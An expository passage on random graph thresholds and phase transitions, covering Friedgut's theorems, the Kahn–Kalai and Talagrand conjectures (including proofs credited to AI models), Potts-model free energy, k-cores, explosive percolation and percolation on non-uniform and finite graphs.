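In Friedgut and Kalai's *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, "sharp" has a weaker meaning: the window's width tends to zero, but not necessarily relative to p_c. For a million vertices, 1/log n is about 0.07, while the connectivity threshold is at p = 0.000014, so the basic bound gives no information for sparse graphs. A refinement in the same paper bounds the width relative to p_c by a constant times log(1/p_c)/log n. This tends to zero if p_c shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n, for example like 1/log n, and the threshold is then sharp in the strict sense. If p_c is of order 1/n, the ratio stays near one and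 the bound does not establish sharpness. Every threshold in the list above, including the one for the giant component, lies in the range where symmetry alone does not determine whether the threshold is sharp or coarse.

A property can also have a sharp threshold without being symmetric. Blanchard, Curien and colleagues (2025), in *A phase transition in Erdős-Barak random graphs*, studied graphs with numbered vertices and paths along which the numbers always increase. They located a sharp transition at (log n − log log n)/n, with a window of order 1/n. The condition depends on the numbering, so it lacks the symmetry of a graph property.

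### Coarse thresholds come from small subgraphs

Friedgut (1999), in *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-SAT problem*, found that if a monotone property of sparse graphs has a coarse threshold, then within the threshold window it nearly coincides with the property of containing at least one graph from a list of small graphs. How large the listed graphs must be depends on the accuracy wanted, not on n.

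Russo's formula helps to show why. Multiplying it by p gives

p · dP/dp = the average number of edges that are both present and pivotal.

The left-hand side measures how fast P rises when p grows by a given percentage. If the transition is spread over a constant factor of p, this rate must stay bounded somewhere inside the window, however large the graph is. At that point, on average, only a bounded number of the edges present determine whether the graph has the property.

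For triangles, the present and pivotal edges are the three edges of the triangle when the graph has exactly one. Their average number is three times the probability of exactly one triangle and never exceeds 3/e, or about 1.1. For connectivity, they are the edges whose removal would disconnect the graph, and near the threshold nearly all of them attach to a vertex of degree one. At an average degree of log n, the average number of these edges is (log n)/e, which is 5.1 for a million vertices and 9.3 for a hundred billion. This number grows without limit as n increases, so the threshold is sharp.

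The difficult part of Friedgut's theorem is getting from a bounded number of pivotal edges to a recognisable small pattern. If a threshold is coarse, inserting some fixed small graph that is not too rare in G(n,p) raises the probability of the property by a definite amount. Inserting a triangle at c = 1 raises the probability of containing a triangle from 15 per cent to 100. Inserting one into a graph of a million vertices near the connectivity threshold changes the probability of connectivity by about one part in a million, since it only ensures that three particular vertices are not isolated. Mathematicians can use the theorem to prove a threshold sharp by showing that no such small graph has a large effect.

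The logarithm in the connectivity threshold also suggests that connectivity does not behave like the property of containing a fixed graph. Thresholds for such properties are pure powers of n, with no logarithm.

### A sharp line that moves with the cut-off

Let α be a fixed share between 0 and 1, and consider the property that some component holds at least a share α of the vertices. It is monotone, and its threshold is sharp. By the equation for the giant component's share S, that share reaches α at

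c = −ln(1 − α)/α.

In a large graph the actual share is almost always close to S. The largest component almost surely falls short of the cut-off when c is slightly below this value and exceeds it when c is slightly above.

| Cut-off α | Average degree at the threshold | Edges for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 502,500 |
| 50% | 1.386 | 693,000 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 1,279,000 |

The transition at the 50 per cent cut-off is very narrow. Kang and Petrášek's formula for the spread of the giant component's size implies that, in a graph with a million vertices, the probability that some component contains at least half of them rises from 10 to 90 per cent as c increases from about 1.384 to 1.389. Over the same range, the giant component grows by less than half a percentage point. The graph changes very little near the cut-off, even though the property goes from almost surely false to almost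 surely true.

Any quantity that stays close to its average in large systems can produce a sharp threshold. For example, the property of having at least 0.7n edges has a sharp threshold at an average degree of 1.4, purely because of the law of large numbers, and the graph undergoes no structural change there. Turning a gradually rising quantity into a yes-or-no property by choosing a cut-off can create a sharp threshold almost anywhere, so the sharpness is not evidence that the quantity itself jumps.

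If the cut-off for the largest component is a share of the vertices that shrinks as the graph grows, such as n^0.9 vertices, the sharp threshold is at c = 1 regardless of the exact cut-off. In a finite graph this is only approximate. With a million vertices, a cut-off of 1 per cent falls inside the critical window, where the largest component's size still varies widely from run to run.

### Estimating thresholds by counting

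Sharpness describes how wide a transition is. In 2006, Kahn and Kalai proposed a conjecture about where the transition occurs, which applies to every monotone property.

The easy way to show that a property is unlikely is to find something simpler that it requires. Suppose every graph with the property contains at least one graph from some list of smaller graphs. The probability of the property is then at most the expected number of listed graphs in G(n,p), which is the sum of p^(number of edges) over the list. If this sum is at most ½, then p ≤ p_c. The expectation threshold q is the largest p for which some list has a sum of at most ½, so q ≤ p_c.

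Kahn and Kalai conjectured that q is never far too low. For some universal constant K,

p_c ≤ K · q · log ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of edges in the largest minimal graph with the property (or 2, if that is larger). A graph is minimal if removing any edge would destroy the property. For perfect matchings the minimal graphs are the matchings themselves, so ℓ = n/2. Keith Frankston, Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park proved a variant of the conjecture in a paper published in 2021. Park and Huy Tuan Pham announced a proof of the full statement in 2022.

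Perfect matchings show that the logarithm is necessary. Every graph with a perfect matching contains at least one of the n − 1 possible edges at vertex 1, and listing those edges shows that q is at least about 1/(2n). Counting can't give a much higher bound. With a million vertices and an average degree of 3, the expected number of perfect matchings is around 10 to the power 21,000, but it comes almost entirely from extremely rare graphs. About 50,000 vertices have no edges, so there is almost surely no perfect matching. The threshold is (log n)/n because every vertex needs an edge, and when edges are added at random, the last few vertices take a long time to get one. The same delay occurs when someone collects random coupons until they have a full set.

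According to Akhmejanova and Kupavskii, a widely held rule of thumb is that a threshold has a logarithmic factor exactly when the property has a coupon-collecting obstacle. The square of a Hamilton cycle, in which each vertex is also linked to the vertices two steps away along the cycle, fits the rule. Its threshold is n^(−1/2), without a logarithm. In a graph with a million vertices, that gives an average degree of 1,000, well above the level at which vertices with too few edges are an obstacle.

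Akhmejanova and Kupavskii studied a version of the process that allows some choice. In each round a random vertex arrives with s random candidate partners, and a builder picks one of them. With s = 1 this is the ordinary random process. They proved that a builder who plays well needs on the order of n + (n log n)/s rounds to connect the graph. For a million vertices, the leading formula for small s gives 6.9 million rounds with one candidate and 4.6 million with two. The ordinary process takes longer because it leaves the last unconnected vertices to chance. Once s is of order log n, the builder can link those vertices deliberately, and the logarithm disappears.

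The Kahn–Kalai bound has settled problems that once needed long, specialised proofs. Shamir's problem is to find when random groups of three among n points first include a selection that covers every point exactly once. After decades of work by others, Anders Johansson, Kahn and Van Vu showed that each group must be present with a probability of order (log n)/n². *Probabilistic and game thresholds* (2026) notes that this result now follows from the general theorem, and that mathematicians had thought the Kahn–Kalai conjecture difficult precisely because it would imply this result. However, the bound locates a threshold only to within a logarithmic factor and does not show whether the threshold is sharp. Applying it also requires showing that no better list exists, which can be hard.

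### The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture

Kahn and Kalai's work began with a more specific conjecture about the property of containing a given graph H, which may grow with n. It considers only the subgraphs of H instead of every possible list. Let p_E be the smallest p at which the expected number of copies of each subgraph of H is at least ½. This is a lower bound for p_c, since a graph that contains H also contains all of H's subgraphs. The "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture is that p_c is at most a constant times p_E log(size of H).

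For years there was almost no progress on the second conjecture. In August 2025, Dubroff and colleagues proved that the conjectured bound is never too low by more than a factor of order (log n)². They also proved the bound without any extra factor when p_E is below 1/(3n). Their method compares the number of copies of a smaller graph F inside H with the number expected in a random graph of slightly higher density than H allows. In a companion paper that October, they proved the best possible comparison when F is a clique (a set of vertices with all possible edges among them), a cycle, or a tree of bounded degree. Proving it for every F would establish the conjecture.

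Tran (2026), in *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, reduced the excess to a single factor of log(size of H). The proof repeatedly picks out a core of H that is unusually likely to appear in a random copy of H. Each core has less than 1/64 of the edges of the graph before it, so the number of steps is at most logarithmic, which produces the extra factor. Tran also proved the full conjecture for trees and for graphs in which the logarithm of the highest degree does not exceed the average degree. These include all regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same degree. The general case was still open when Tran's paper appeared in September 2026.

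### Talagrand's conjecture and the AI proofs

Michel Talagrand had proposed a different improvement in 2010. Allow the graphs on a list to carry weights, and require only that the weights of the listed graphs inside any graph with the property add up to at least 1. With this extra freedom, one can sometimes prove that a property is unlikely at a higher p. The resulting fractional expectation threshold q_f therefore satisfies

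p_E ≤ q ≤ q_f ≤ p_c

for the property of containing H. Talagrand conjectured that weights never help by more than a constant factor, so that q_f ≤ Cq for every monotone property.

By October 2025, a result of Pham's combined with earlier work by Fischer and Person had reduced the possible gap to a factor of order log log N, where N is the number of possible edges. *Fractional vs. Expectation Thresholds* (Fischer and Person, 2025) reviews this progress. In September 2026, *A dimension-free comparison between expectation thresholds and fractional expectation thresholds* (Park, 2026) replaced this factor with a bound that depends on q rather than on N. Later that month, *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold* (Fang and Wang, 2026) lowered the factor to 64 log*(N + 2), where log* counts how many times one must take the base-2 logarithm before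 the result is 1 or less. For a graph with a million vertices, log*(N + 2) is 5, and log* is at most 5 for any number of up to 19,000 digits. GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, developed the proof under Fang and Wang's guidance, and they checked it.

Their bound was the best known for less than two weeks. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of Talagrand's conjecture itself, with a constant factor, and Fang and Wang now keep their paper online only as a historical record. A few days earlier, in *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1*, Park and Talagrand (2026) had presented a proof of another of Talagrand's conjectures. The model GPT-6 Astra had generated the entire proof, and Park and Talagrand called it "very beautiful" and claimed no credit for it.

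The October proof also supplies the missing step for Talagrand's discrete convexity conjecture, which Ascoli and colleagues had restated in terms of thresholds in August 2026. The restatement uses collections of graphs that are closed under removing edges and contain G(n,p) with probability at least 1 − 1/(2k). The k-threshold of a monotone property is the smallest p beyond which one can always overlay k graphs from any such collection to make a graph with the property. For k = 1 this is p_c, which can exceed q by a logarithmic factor. The conjecture is that this factor disappears for some larger fixed k. Chen Li had recently proved the weighted version, and Fang and Wang note that only Talagrand's bound on q_f remained to be proved.

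OpenAI's proof closes the gap between q and q_f, but it does not imply the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture. That conjecture concerns p_E, a simpler count, and nobody has yet shown in general that q is within a constant factor of p_E.

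## In what sense this is a phase transition

Physicists use "phase transition" in a narrower sense than "rapid change". The appearance of the giant component meets their definition, though the change is more gradual than the examples from physics would suggest. The thresholds for triangles and connectivity do not meet the definition.

### The physicist's definition

In *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*, Martin, Monasson and Zecchina describe a phase transition as the onset of collective behaviour in a system of many elements that follow simple laws. The experimenter varies a control parameter, such as temperature, and watches an order parameter, which is zero in one phase and positive in the other. For iron, the order parameter is the magnetization, which vanishes above 770 °C. For the random graph G(n,p), the control parameter is the average degree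 c and the order parameter is the fraction S of vertices in the giant component.

The strict definition of a phase transition also requires a singular point, a value of the control parameter at which the free energy per element is not analytic in the limit of infinitely many elements. The free energy is the function physicists differentiate to obtain a system's measurable averages. A function is analytic at a point if a single power series reproduces it on both sides of that point. The absolute value of x is not analytic at zero, where its graph has a corner. The function that equals x³ for positive x and zero for negative x is not analytic at zero either, although its graph looks smooth there, because no single power series fits both halves.

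### No finite graph has one

Of the 64 possible graphs on four vertices, 38 are connected, and sorting them by their number of edges gives the probability of connectivity:

16p³(1 − p)³ + 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

For any finite n, the probability that a random graph has a given property is a polynomial in p, so it is analytic everywhere. A particular graph with L edges has probability p^L(1 − p)^(N − L), where N is the number of possible edges (Engel, Monasson and Hartmann, *On large deviation properties of Erdös-Rényi random graphs*), and adding this up over all graphs with the property gives the polynomial. The average size of the largest component and the average number of components are also polynomials in p. Similarly, Martin and colleagues point out that a finite magnet's partition function is a finite sum of smooth terms, so it has no singularity at any positive temperature.

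But a polynomial of high degree can bend sharply, and with a thousand vertices the polynomial's degree can be as high as 499,500. As n grows, the curves approach one with a corner, though none of them has a corner itself. With 10^25 vertices, about as many as there are molecules in a large glass of water, the critical window would be only about 0.00000004 wide in average degree. A glass of water is also finite, so the definition applies to it only as an idealization, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

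For the singular point to appear, the limit must also keep c fixed, which means that p shrinks like 1/n as n grows. If p stays fixed instead, the graph is almost surely connected in the limit for every positive p, and there is no transition.

### Counting the components

The number of components is the analogue of the free energy. A graph with n vertices and no edges has n components. Each new edge merges two components, unless both its ends already lie in the same one. After cn/2 edges, with c < 1, the components are still so small that almost every edge has merged two of them, so about n − cn/2 components remain, or 1 − c/2 per vertex.

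Above c = 1, an edge is wasted with probability S², the chance that both ends fall in the giant component. The slope of the number of components per vertex is therefore −½(1 − S²) instead of −½. Adding up the losses gives

components per vertex = (x − x²/2)/c,

where x = c(1 − S) is the average degree among the vertices outside the giant component. Combined with the equation for S, this means that x is the number below 1 for which xe^(−x) = ce^(−c). At c = 2, for example, x is 0.41 and the graph has about 0.16 components per vertex. Below the threshold x is simply c, and the formula reduces to 1 − c/2.

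The two halves of the curve fit together very closely at c = 1:

| At c = 1 | Approached from below | Approached from above |
|---|---|---|
| Components per vertex | ½ | ½ |
| First derivative | −½ | −½ |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Third derivative | 0 | 4 |

Above the threshold, the second derivative equals S times the slope of S. This product is zero at c = 1 because S is zero there. The third derivative includes the square of the slope. S starts to rise with slope 2, so the third derivative jumps by 4 at c = 1.

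A singularity in the third derivative is practically invisible in a count of components. A graph with a million vertices and 550,000 edges has an average degree of c = 1.1. The straight line 1 − c/2 predicts 450,000 components, and the correct formula gives about 450,550, because roughly 550 edges joined vertices that were already connected. Yet the largest component now holds more than a sixth of the vertices. The gap between the formulas is much larger at c = 2, where the straight line predicts no components and the graph still has about 162,000.

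### A free energy without energy

This count doesn't involve energy, but a model of magnetism explains why it plays the role of a free energy. In the Potts model each of n sites has one of q colours, and each pair of sites with the same colour lowers the energy by one unit. With two colours this is the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet. The partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all colourings, where E is the colouring's energy and T is the temperature. The free energy per site is −(T/n) log Z.

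Cees Fortuin and Piet Kasteleyn showed that Z is also a sum over graphs. Each pair of sites contributes a factor of e^(1/T) if the colours match and 1 if they don't. Write this factor as 1 + v when they match, with v = e^(1/T) − 1. Multiplying everything out then means choosing either the 1 or the v for every pair. Draw an edge wherever the choice is v. Edges can join only sites of the same colour, so each component has a single colour, which can be any of the q. Therefore

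Z = Σ v^(number of edges) · q^(number of components),

where the sum runs over all graphs on the n sites. If v = p/(1 − p), the powers of v are proportional to the probabilities of the graphs in G(n,p). Apart from a factor that doesn't depend on q, Z is then the average of q^(number of components) in the random graph.

With q = 1 there is only one colouring, so this average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The slope of the logarithm at q = 1 is the average number of components. That number therefore determines the Potts model's free energy near q = 1, to first order in q − 1. The slope can be taken because the formula for Z also works when q is not a whole number, even though a model with 1.001 colours makes no physical sense.

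Martin and colleagues used this correspondence to rederive the giant component. They wrote the free energy as a function of a trial share s for the largest component and looked for the minimum. For small s and c close to 1, their function is, apart from a constant,

(1 − c)s²/2 + s³/6.

Below c = 1, this expression is smallest at s = 0. Above c = 1, its first term is negative and the minimum moves to s = 2(c − 1), which is the correct value close to the threshold. The method isn't rigorous, because it solves the problem for whole numbers of colours and then extends the answer to values near one. But its full version gives the same equation for S as the branching process.

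### Milder than a magnet

Martin and colleagues also treat a magnet in which every atom acts equally on every other. If m is its magnetization and the critical temperature is 1, the corresponding function is

(T − 1)m²/2 + m⁴/12.

Turning every atom upside down changes the magnetization m to −m but leaves the energy the same, so the free energy cannot contain a cubic term in m. No such symmetry applies to the share of vertices in a component, because that share is never negative. As a result, the magnetization grows like a square root, √(3(1 − T)), while the giant component grows linearly. One per cent past the critical point, the magnet has about 17 per cent of its full magnetization and the giant component has 2 per cent of the vertices.

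The power that describes such growth is a critical exponent. Several quantities in the random graph have one, with ε standing for the distance of c from 1:

| Quantity | Behaviour near the threshold | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Giant component's share, above c = 1 | 2ε | β = 1 |
| Average size of a vertex's component, outside the giant | 1/ε | γ = 1 |
| Components per vertex, departure from 1 − c/2 | (2/3)ε³ | α = −1, since 2 − α = 3 |
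| Number of components with k vertices, at c = 1 | 0.4n/k^(5/2) | τ = 5/2 |

According to the last row, a graph with a million vertices at c = 1 has about four components with exactly 100 vertices.

These are percolation's mean-field exponents, which hold when any element can connect to any other, regardless of distance. Physicists care about exponents because they don't depend on a system's details. Iron and nickel lose their magnetism at very different temperatures, but their magnetization vanishes with the same exponent. Exponents do depend on dimension, however. For percolation on a flat grid, β is 5/36, so the infinite component's share rises from zero much more steeply than in the random graph.

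### Continuous and first-order transitions

At 100 °C and normal pressure, water and steam can coexist, and as the water boils its density drops more than a thousandfold. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) uses density as the order parameter for boiling. A jump in the order parameter marks a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero, however steeply, and the two phases do not coexist at the critical point.

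The name "first-order" comes from Paul Ehrenfest, who classified transitions by the lowest derivative of the free energy that jumps. In his scheme, boiling is first-order, the magnet with equal interactions is second-order, and the random graph is third-order. Most physicists today divide transitions only into first-order and continuous, and often use "second-order" for any continuous transition.

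The giant component's share of the graph grows continuously from zero. Kang and Petrášek point out that Erdős and Rényi's "double jump" is not a real jump. Components of order log n and n^(2/3) both make up a share of the graph that tends to zero as n grows. The label "first-order", which Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli apply to the emergence of life, therefore doesn't describe the buttons and threads.

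The transition is continuous partly because the edges are independent. Engel and colleagues studied random graphs in which each component multiplies the graph's probability by an extra factor of q, so values above 1 favour fragmented graphs. Up to q = 2 the giant component still grows from zero, but for larger q it appears abruptly. Their equations imply that at q = 3 it goes from nothing to half of all the vertices at once, while the average degree jumps from 0.92 to 1.39. The bias keeps the components separate until the graph has so many edges that a single large component becomes more probable.

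For percolation on grids, continuity was much harder to prove. It meant ruling out an infinite component exactly at the critical probability, since the component's share would then start with a jump. Mathematicians had done this for the two-dimensional grid and for grids of at least 11 dimensions, but not for dimensions 3 to 10, which include ordinary space. In 2026 an Anthropic model proved that the transition is continuous in those dimensions too (Alonso 2026, *Reseña de «AI solves a ‘holy grail’ problem from probability theory»*). According to Gil Kalai's blog Combinatorics and more, the proof went by way of a conjecture about percolation on general graphs that Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan made in 2024. Many mathematicians had expected a counterexample to that conjecture. The proof comes with a verification in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

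### The 3-core appears with a jump

The ordinary random graph does contain a structure that appears all at once. The k-core is the largest part of a graph in which every vertex has at least k neighbours within that part. The 3-core, for example, is what remains after repeatedly deleting vertices with fewer than three neighbours until there are no such vertices left. In 1996, Boris Pittel, Joel Spencer and Nicholas Wormald worked out when a core survives this pruning, and *The k-core and branching processes* starts from their result.

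The textbook chapter *Introduction to graphs* shows the pruning on a random graph with 50,000 vertices. The 2-core starts to grow at c = 1, at first even more slowly than the giant component. The 3-core does not appear until c reaches about 3.35, and it then immediately contains about 27 per cent of the vertices.

The difference lies in how many neighbours a vertex needs. A vertex belongs to the giant component if at least one of its neighbours does, which led to the equation S = 1 − e^(−cS). For the 3-core, follow an edge to one of its ends and let r be the probability that this vertex survives the pruning. It already has the edge that led to it, so it needs at least two surviving neighbours among the rest. The number of these follows a Poisson distribution with mean cr, and so

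r = 1 − e^(−cr)(1 + cr).

When S is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is close to cS, so a tiny positive solution can exist as soon as c exceeds one. When r is small, the right-hand side of the second equation is only about (cr)²/2, which is far less than r. A small core cannot persist because too few vertices have two surviving neighbours. As c increases, a positive solution first appears at c = 3.35, where r is already 0.54. A randomly chosen vertex needs at least three surviving neighbours to be in the core, which at this point has a probability of 0.27.

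The number of edges at which the 3-core first appears varies from one finite random graph to another. *Asymptotic normality of the k-core in random graphs* puts this variation at the order of √n edges, or roughly a thousand edges out of nearly 1.7 million in a graph with a million vertices. A single edge completes the first 3-core, which with high probability already contains about 27 per cent of the vertices. No single edge causes a comparable jump in the size of the giant component. The 3-core then keeps growing, quickly at first, and contains 37 per cent of the vertices by c = 3.4.

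Whether the 3-core emerges in a jump depends on how the edges are placed. *Exotic phase transitions of k-cores in clustered networks* (2016) studied networks with many triangles, made by adding links between vertices that share a neighbour. In these networks the 3-core can emerge continuously or in two separate transitions.

### Explosive percolation

At a workshop in 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas proposed a variation on the process of adding random edges one at a time. At each step an agent sees two random candidate edges and adds only one of them. Achlioptas wanted to know whether a clever choice could shift the threshold, and Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze soon proved that it could. Bollobás suggested that the best way to delay the giant component might be the product rule. Under this rule, the agent multiplies the sizes of the two components that each edge would join and adds the edge with the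 smaller product.

The product rule delays the transition, and it also seemed to make it much more abrupt. In 2009 Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Spencer published simulations in *Science* suggesting that the largest component grows from at most √n vertices to at least n/2 within 2n^(2/3) steps. With a million vertices, it would grow from at most a thousand to at least half a million within 20,000 steps. In the ordinary process, the first 20,000 edges after the threshold produce a giant component with less than 8 per cent of the vertices. The three researchers called their evidence conclusive, and the phenomenon became known as explosive percolation.

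There were early signs that the transition might not be discontinuous. *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) notes that component sizes at the supposed jump followed power laws, which are typical of continuous transitions. Da Costa and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, calculated that the transition for a similar rule is continuous, with an exponent β of about 0.0555.

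The simulations could mislead because the exponent is so small. Ignoring constant factors, the giant component's share grows like ε^0.0555, where ε is the distance past the threshold. This is already 0.46 when ε is one millionth, and it is below 0.1 only when ε is less than about 10^(−18). No computer can simulate a graph large enough to resolve such distances.

Riordan and Warnke objected in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* (2011) that the calculation by da Costa and colleagues assumed continuity and did not deal with the product rule itself. Their own short proof covers every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random vertices at each step.

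Suppose the largest component did leap to some share δ of the graph. With two candidate edges, each step involves four vertices and can absorb at most four small components. So for any large k, at least δn/2 vertices must already lie in components of size k or more when δn/(16k) steps remain before the leap. The agent cannot keep this group of components separate for long, because whenever the four vertices fall in different components of the group, either candidate edge would merge two of them, and the agent has to accept one. The larger the components are, the fewer there are, and the sooner these mergers form a giant component. If nearly all the group's vertices lay in components much larger than k, the leap would therefore have come earlier than it did.

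A definite share of the vertices must therefore lie in components of roughly size k, however large k is. Some components at each scale are never chosen in the few steps that remain, so at the moment of the leap each of infinitely many size ranges would still hold at least the same fixed share of the vertices. The leap is impossible because these shares would add up to more than the whole graph.

A jump is easy to arrange with unlimited choice. Someone could tie a million buttons into a thousand clusters of a thousand, then join all the clusters with 999 more threads. The theorem shows that an agent choosing from a fixed number of random candidates at each step never has enough control to produce such a jump. It leaves open whether the largest component's share under the product rule approaches a definite curve as n grows.

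### What the physical case has in addition

In a magnet, aligned atoms have lower energy, but there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. Temperature sets the balance between these two effects, and Martin and colleagues explain the magnet's transition as the point where one overtakes the other. A random graph has no such competing effects. Its edges are independent, and large-scale order arises only because A is connected to C whenever A is connected to B and B to C. *Introduction to graphs* accordingly describes the control parameter as structural, unlike temperature or pressure.

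The Potts model supplies an energy and a temperature only formally, because at q = 1 there is a single colouring and so nothing can fluctuate or align. A magnet below its critical temperature also becomes magnetized in one of two opposite directions, and Solé and De Domenico stress that the choice is random. This symmetry breaking has no direct counterpart in the random graph, because there is no opposite kind of giant component that could have formed instead.

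G(n,p) has no dynamics either. The atoms of a magnet keep flipping, and the material settles toward an equilibrium that depends on the temperature. A random graph is a single draw. Edges can be added one by one in time, but they never move, and the graph does not settle toward anything. Deleting edges at random takes the graph back through the same typical states in reverse, so it shows no hysteresis, the dependence on past history that is common in first-order transitions and lets very pure water stay liquid well below its freezing point.

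### Why triangles and connectivity do not qualify

Under the strict definition, a zero-one law need not be a phase transition, though Martin and colleagues treat the terms as different disciplines' names for the same thing. The limiting probability that a graph contains a triangle, 1 − exp(−c³/6), is analytic for every average degree c, so the triangle threshold has no singular point even in an infinite graph. It also has no order parameter of the usual kind, because the expected number of triangles stays bounded as n grows, so the number per vertex tends to zero at every fixed c.

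Connectivity is a less obvious case because its threshold is sharp. Its probability, plotted against c/log n, becomes a step from 0 to 1 in the limit. However, a step in the probability of a yes-or-no property cannot be the test for a phase transition, because the property of having at least 0.7n edges also produces one without any change in the graph's structure.

The free-energy-like function has no singularity at any average degree c above 1. The connectivity threshold lies at an average degree of about log n, which grows without bound as the graph grows. For a million vertices, the threshold is near c = 14, where the giant component already contains all but about one of the vertices. When the graph becomes connected, the number of components typically falls from two to one, and the giant component's share of the vertices rises from 99.9999 per cent to 100.

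## Thresholds in networks that are not uniformly random

Erdős and Rényi advised anyone describing a real system to drop the assumption that all connections are equally likely. Without that assumption, an average degree of one no longer marks the point where a giant component appears. Depending on how the links are arranged, the giant component may appear earlier or later, grow gradually from the first link, or never appear. The nervous systems that biologists have mapped are far from uniform, but they have many more links than are needed to form a giant component.

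### Uneven degrees

Suppose each vertex has a fixed degree and the edges are otherwise random. To build such a network, give every vertex as many loose ends as its degree and tie the ends together in random pairs. A search that follows an edge then reaches a vertex of degree k with probability proportional to k, since that vertex has k ends to arrive at. It finds k − 1 further edges there. The average number of onward edges is therefore

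⟨k(k − 1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all vertices. Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed proved in 1995, under some technical conditions, that a giant component exists if this ratio is above one and does not if it is below one. In G(n,p) the degrees follow a Poisson distribution and the ratio equals the average degree c, which gives back the old threshold.

In general, the average degree alone does not determine whether a network has a giant component. If a fifth of the vertices have degree three and the rest have no edges, the average degree is only 0.6, but the ratio is two and nearly all the vertices with edges form a single component. If a tenth of the vertices have degree one and the rest have degree two, the average degree is 1.9, but there is no giant component because the edges form only chains and loops.

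Hubs can remove the threshold altogether. In some networks the share of vertices with degree k falls off like k^(−α), with α between 2 and 3. The average degree is then finite, but the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows, because of a few enormous hubs. Suppose someone keeps each edge of such a network at random with probability T. A giant component survives if T is above ⟨k⟩/⟨k(k − 1)⟩, which tends to zero. For α = 2.5 and a smallest degree of one, the approximate values are:

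| Vertices | Largest degree to expect | Share of edges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 630,000 | 0.17% |

Reuven Cohen and colleagues used this calculation in 2000 to explain why the internet should survive the random failure of almost all its routers. But the surviving component is small. In the infinite network with α = 2.5, keeping a tenth of the edges leaves an average degree of 0.19 and a giant component with about 2.4 per cent of the vertices. If only a hundredth of the edges are kept, the giant component has 0.03 per cent. Its share of the vertices grows roughly like T², where T is the fraction of edges kept, so it rises smoothly from zero.

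It is unclear how many real networks behave like this. Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand in 2019 and found strong evidence for a power-law degree distribution in only about 4 per cent.

### Triangles and one-way links

Two friends of the same person are often friends with each other, and two neurons with a common partner are often linked. This clustering leaves fewer edges to reach new vertices, because the edge that completes a triangle joins two vertices that are already connected through the third.

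In a random network where every vertex has four neighbours, each vertex reached along an edge offers three onward edges, so a giant component survives if more than a third of the edges are kept at random. Suppose the edges are instead arranged so that every vertex still has four neighbours but belongs to exactly two triangles. A search that arrives through one triangle can then continue only through the other, which contains two new vertices. If T is the fraction of edges kept, the search reaches each new vertex, either directly or through the triangle's third corner, with probability T + T² − T³. The threshold is the value of T at which twice this probability equals one, which is 0.403. Clustering therefore raises the share of edges needed from 33 to 40 per cent without changing any vertex's degree.

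When links work in only one direction, as most synapses do, a network has two kinds of component. A weakly connected component is one that is connected when directions are ignored. In a strongly connected component, every vertex can reach every other by following the arrows. If each possible arrow among n vertices is present with probability c/n, each vertex has on average about c outgoing and c incoming arrows. The giant weak component appears at c = ½, because ignoring directions doubles the average degree, but the giant strong component appears only at c = 1.

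Richard Karp and Tomasz Łuczak independently worked out the size of the strong component in 1990. A vertex belongs to it if the searches forward and backward from that vertex both go on indefinitely. Each search does so with probability S, where S = 1 − e^(−cS), and the two are nearly independent, so the component contains a fraction S² of the vertices. At c = 2, a signal from a typical neuron in such a net can reach 80 per cent of the others, but only 63 per cent can all reach one another. The relative difference is larger just above the threshold, where the figures at c = 1.1 are 17.6 and 3.1 per cent.

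### Any finite graph

Molloy and Reed's condition still assumes that the edges are random once the degrees are given. Christoph, Morawski and Wigderson (2026), in *The critical probability for percolation on finite graphs*, dropped that assumption as well. They found that when each edge of essentially any finite graph is kept with probability p, the critical value of p is 1/λ, where λ is the graph's spectral radius. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the table with a 1 for each linked pair of vertices and a 0 for every other pair. It equals the degree if all vertices have the same degree, and otherwise exceeds the average degree.

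The spectral radius λ matters because it limits the number of routes through the graph. A graph with n vertices has at most nλ^k walks of k steps, and a path of k edges survives with probability p^k. If p = (1 − ε)/λ, the expected number of surviving paths is therefore at most n/ε. A component with m vertices contains at least m²/2 paths, so m is unlikely to be much larger than √n. At half the critical probability, any graph with a million vertices has at most a one per cent chance of containing a component with 20,000 or more vertices.

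Above the critical value, Christoph and colleagues prove that a component of order λ probably exists, which can be far smaller than a giant component. Their example is a graph made of many separate cliques, groups in which every pair of vertices is linked. With 10,000 cliques of 101 vertices each, every vertex has degree 100, so the critical probability is 0.01. At p = 0.02, each clique behaves like a small random graph with average degree two, and about 80 of its vertices form a connected component. But no component can have more than 101 of the 1,010,000 vertices, even if every edge survives. A random graph with the same number of vertices and edges, thinned in the same way, would have a component of about 800,000 vertices.

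After the thinning, about a million edges remain inside the groups. Adding only about 8,000 more at random between groups would be enough to start a giant component, because each new edge can join two clusters of 80.

A star, one hub linked to a million other vertices, fails differently. Its spectral radius λ is 1,000, so the critical probability is 0.001, even though the average degree is just under two. The hub keeps about a thousand of its edges at that probability and about two thousand at twice that probability. In general, its component contains a share p of the vertices. The component grows linearly from zero as p increases, and nothing happens at 0.001 except that its size passes λ.

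It is still an open question what would guarantee a component containing a fixed share of the vertices. Christoph and colleagues explain that a very small part of a graph can determine λ. For example, if a million vertices have about ten random links each, and 1,001 of them are also all linked to one another, the critical probability falls to about 0.001. At p = 0.002 most of that cluster stays connected, but a large component forms in the rest of the network only when p reaches about 0.1.

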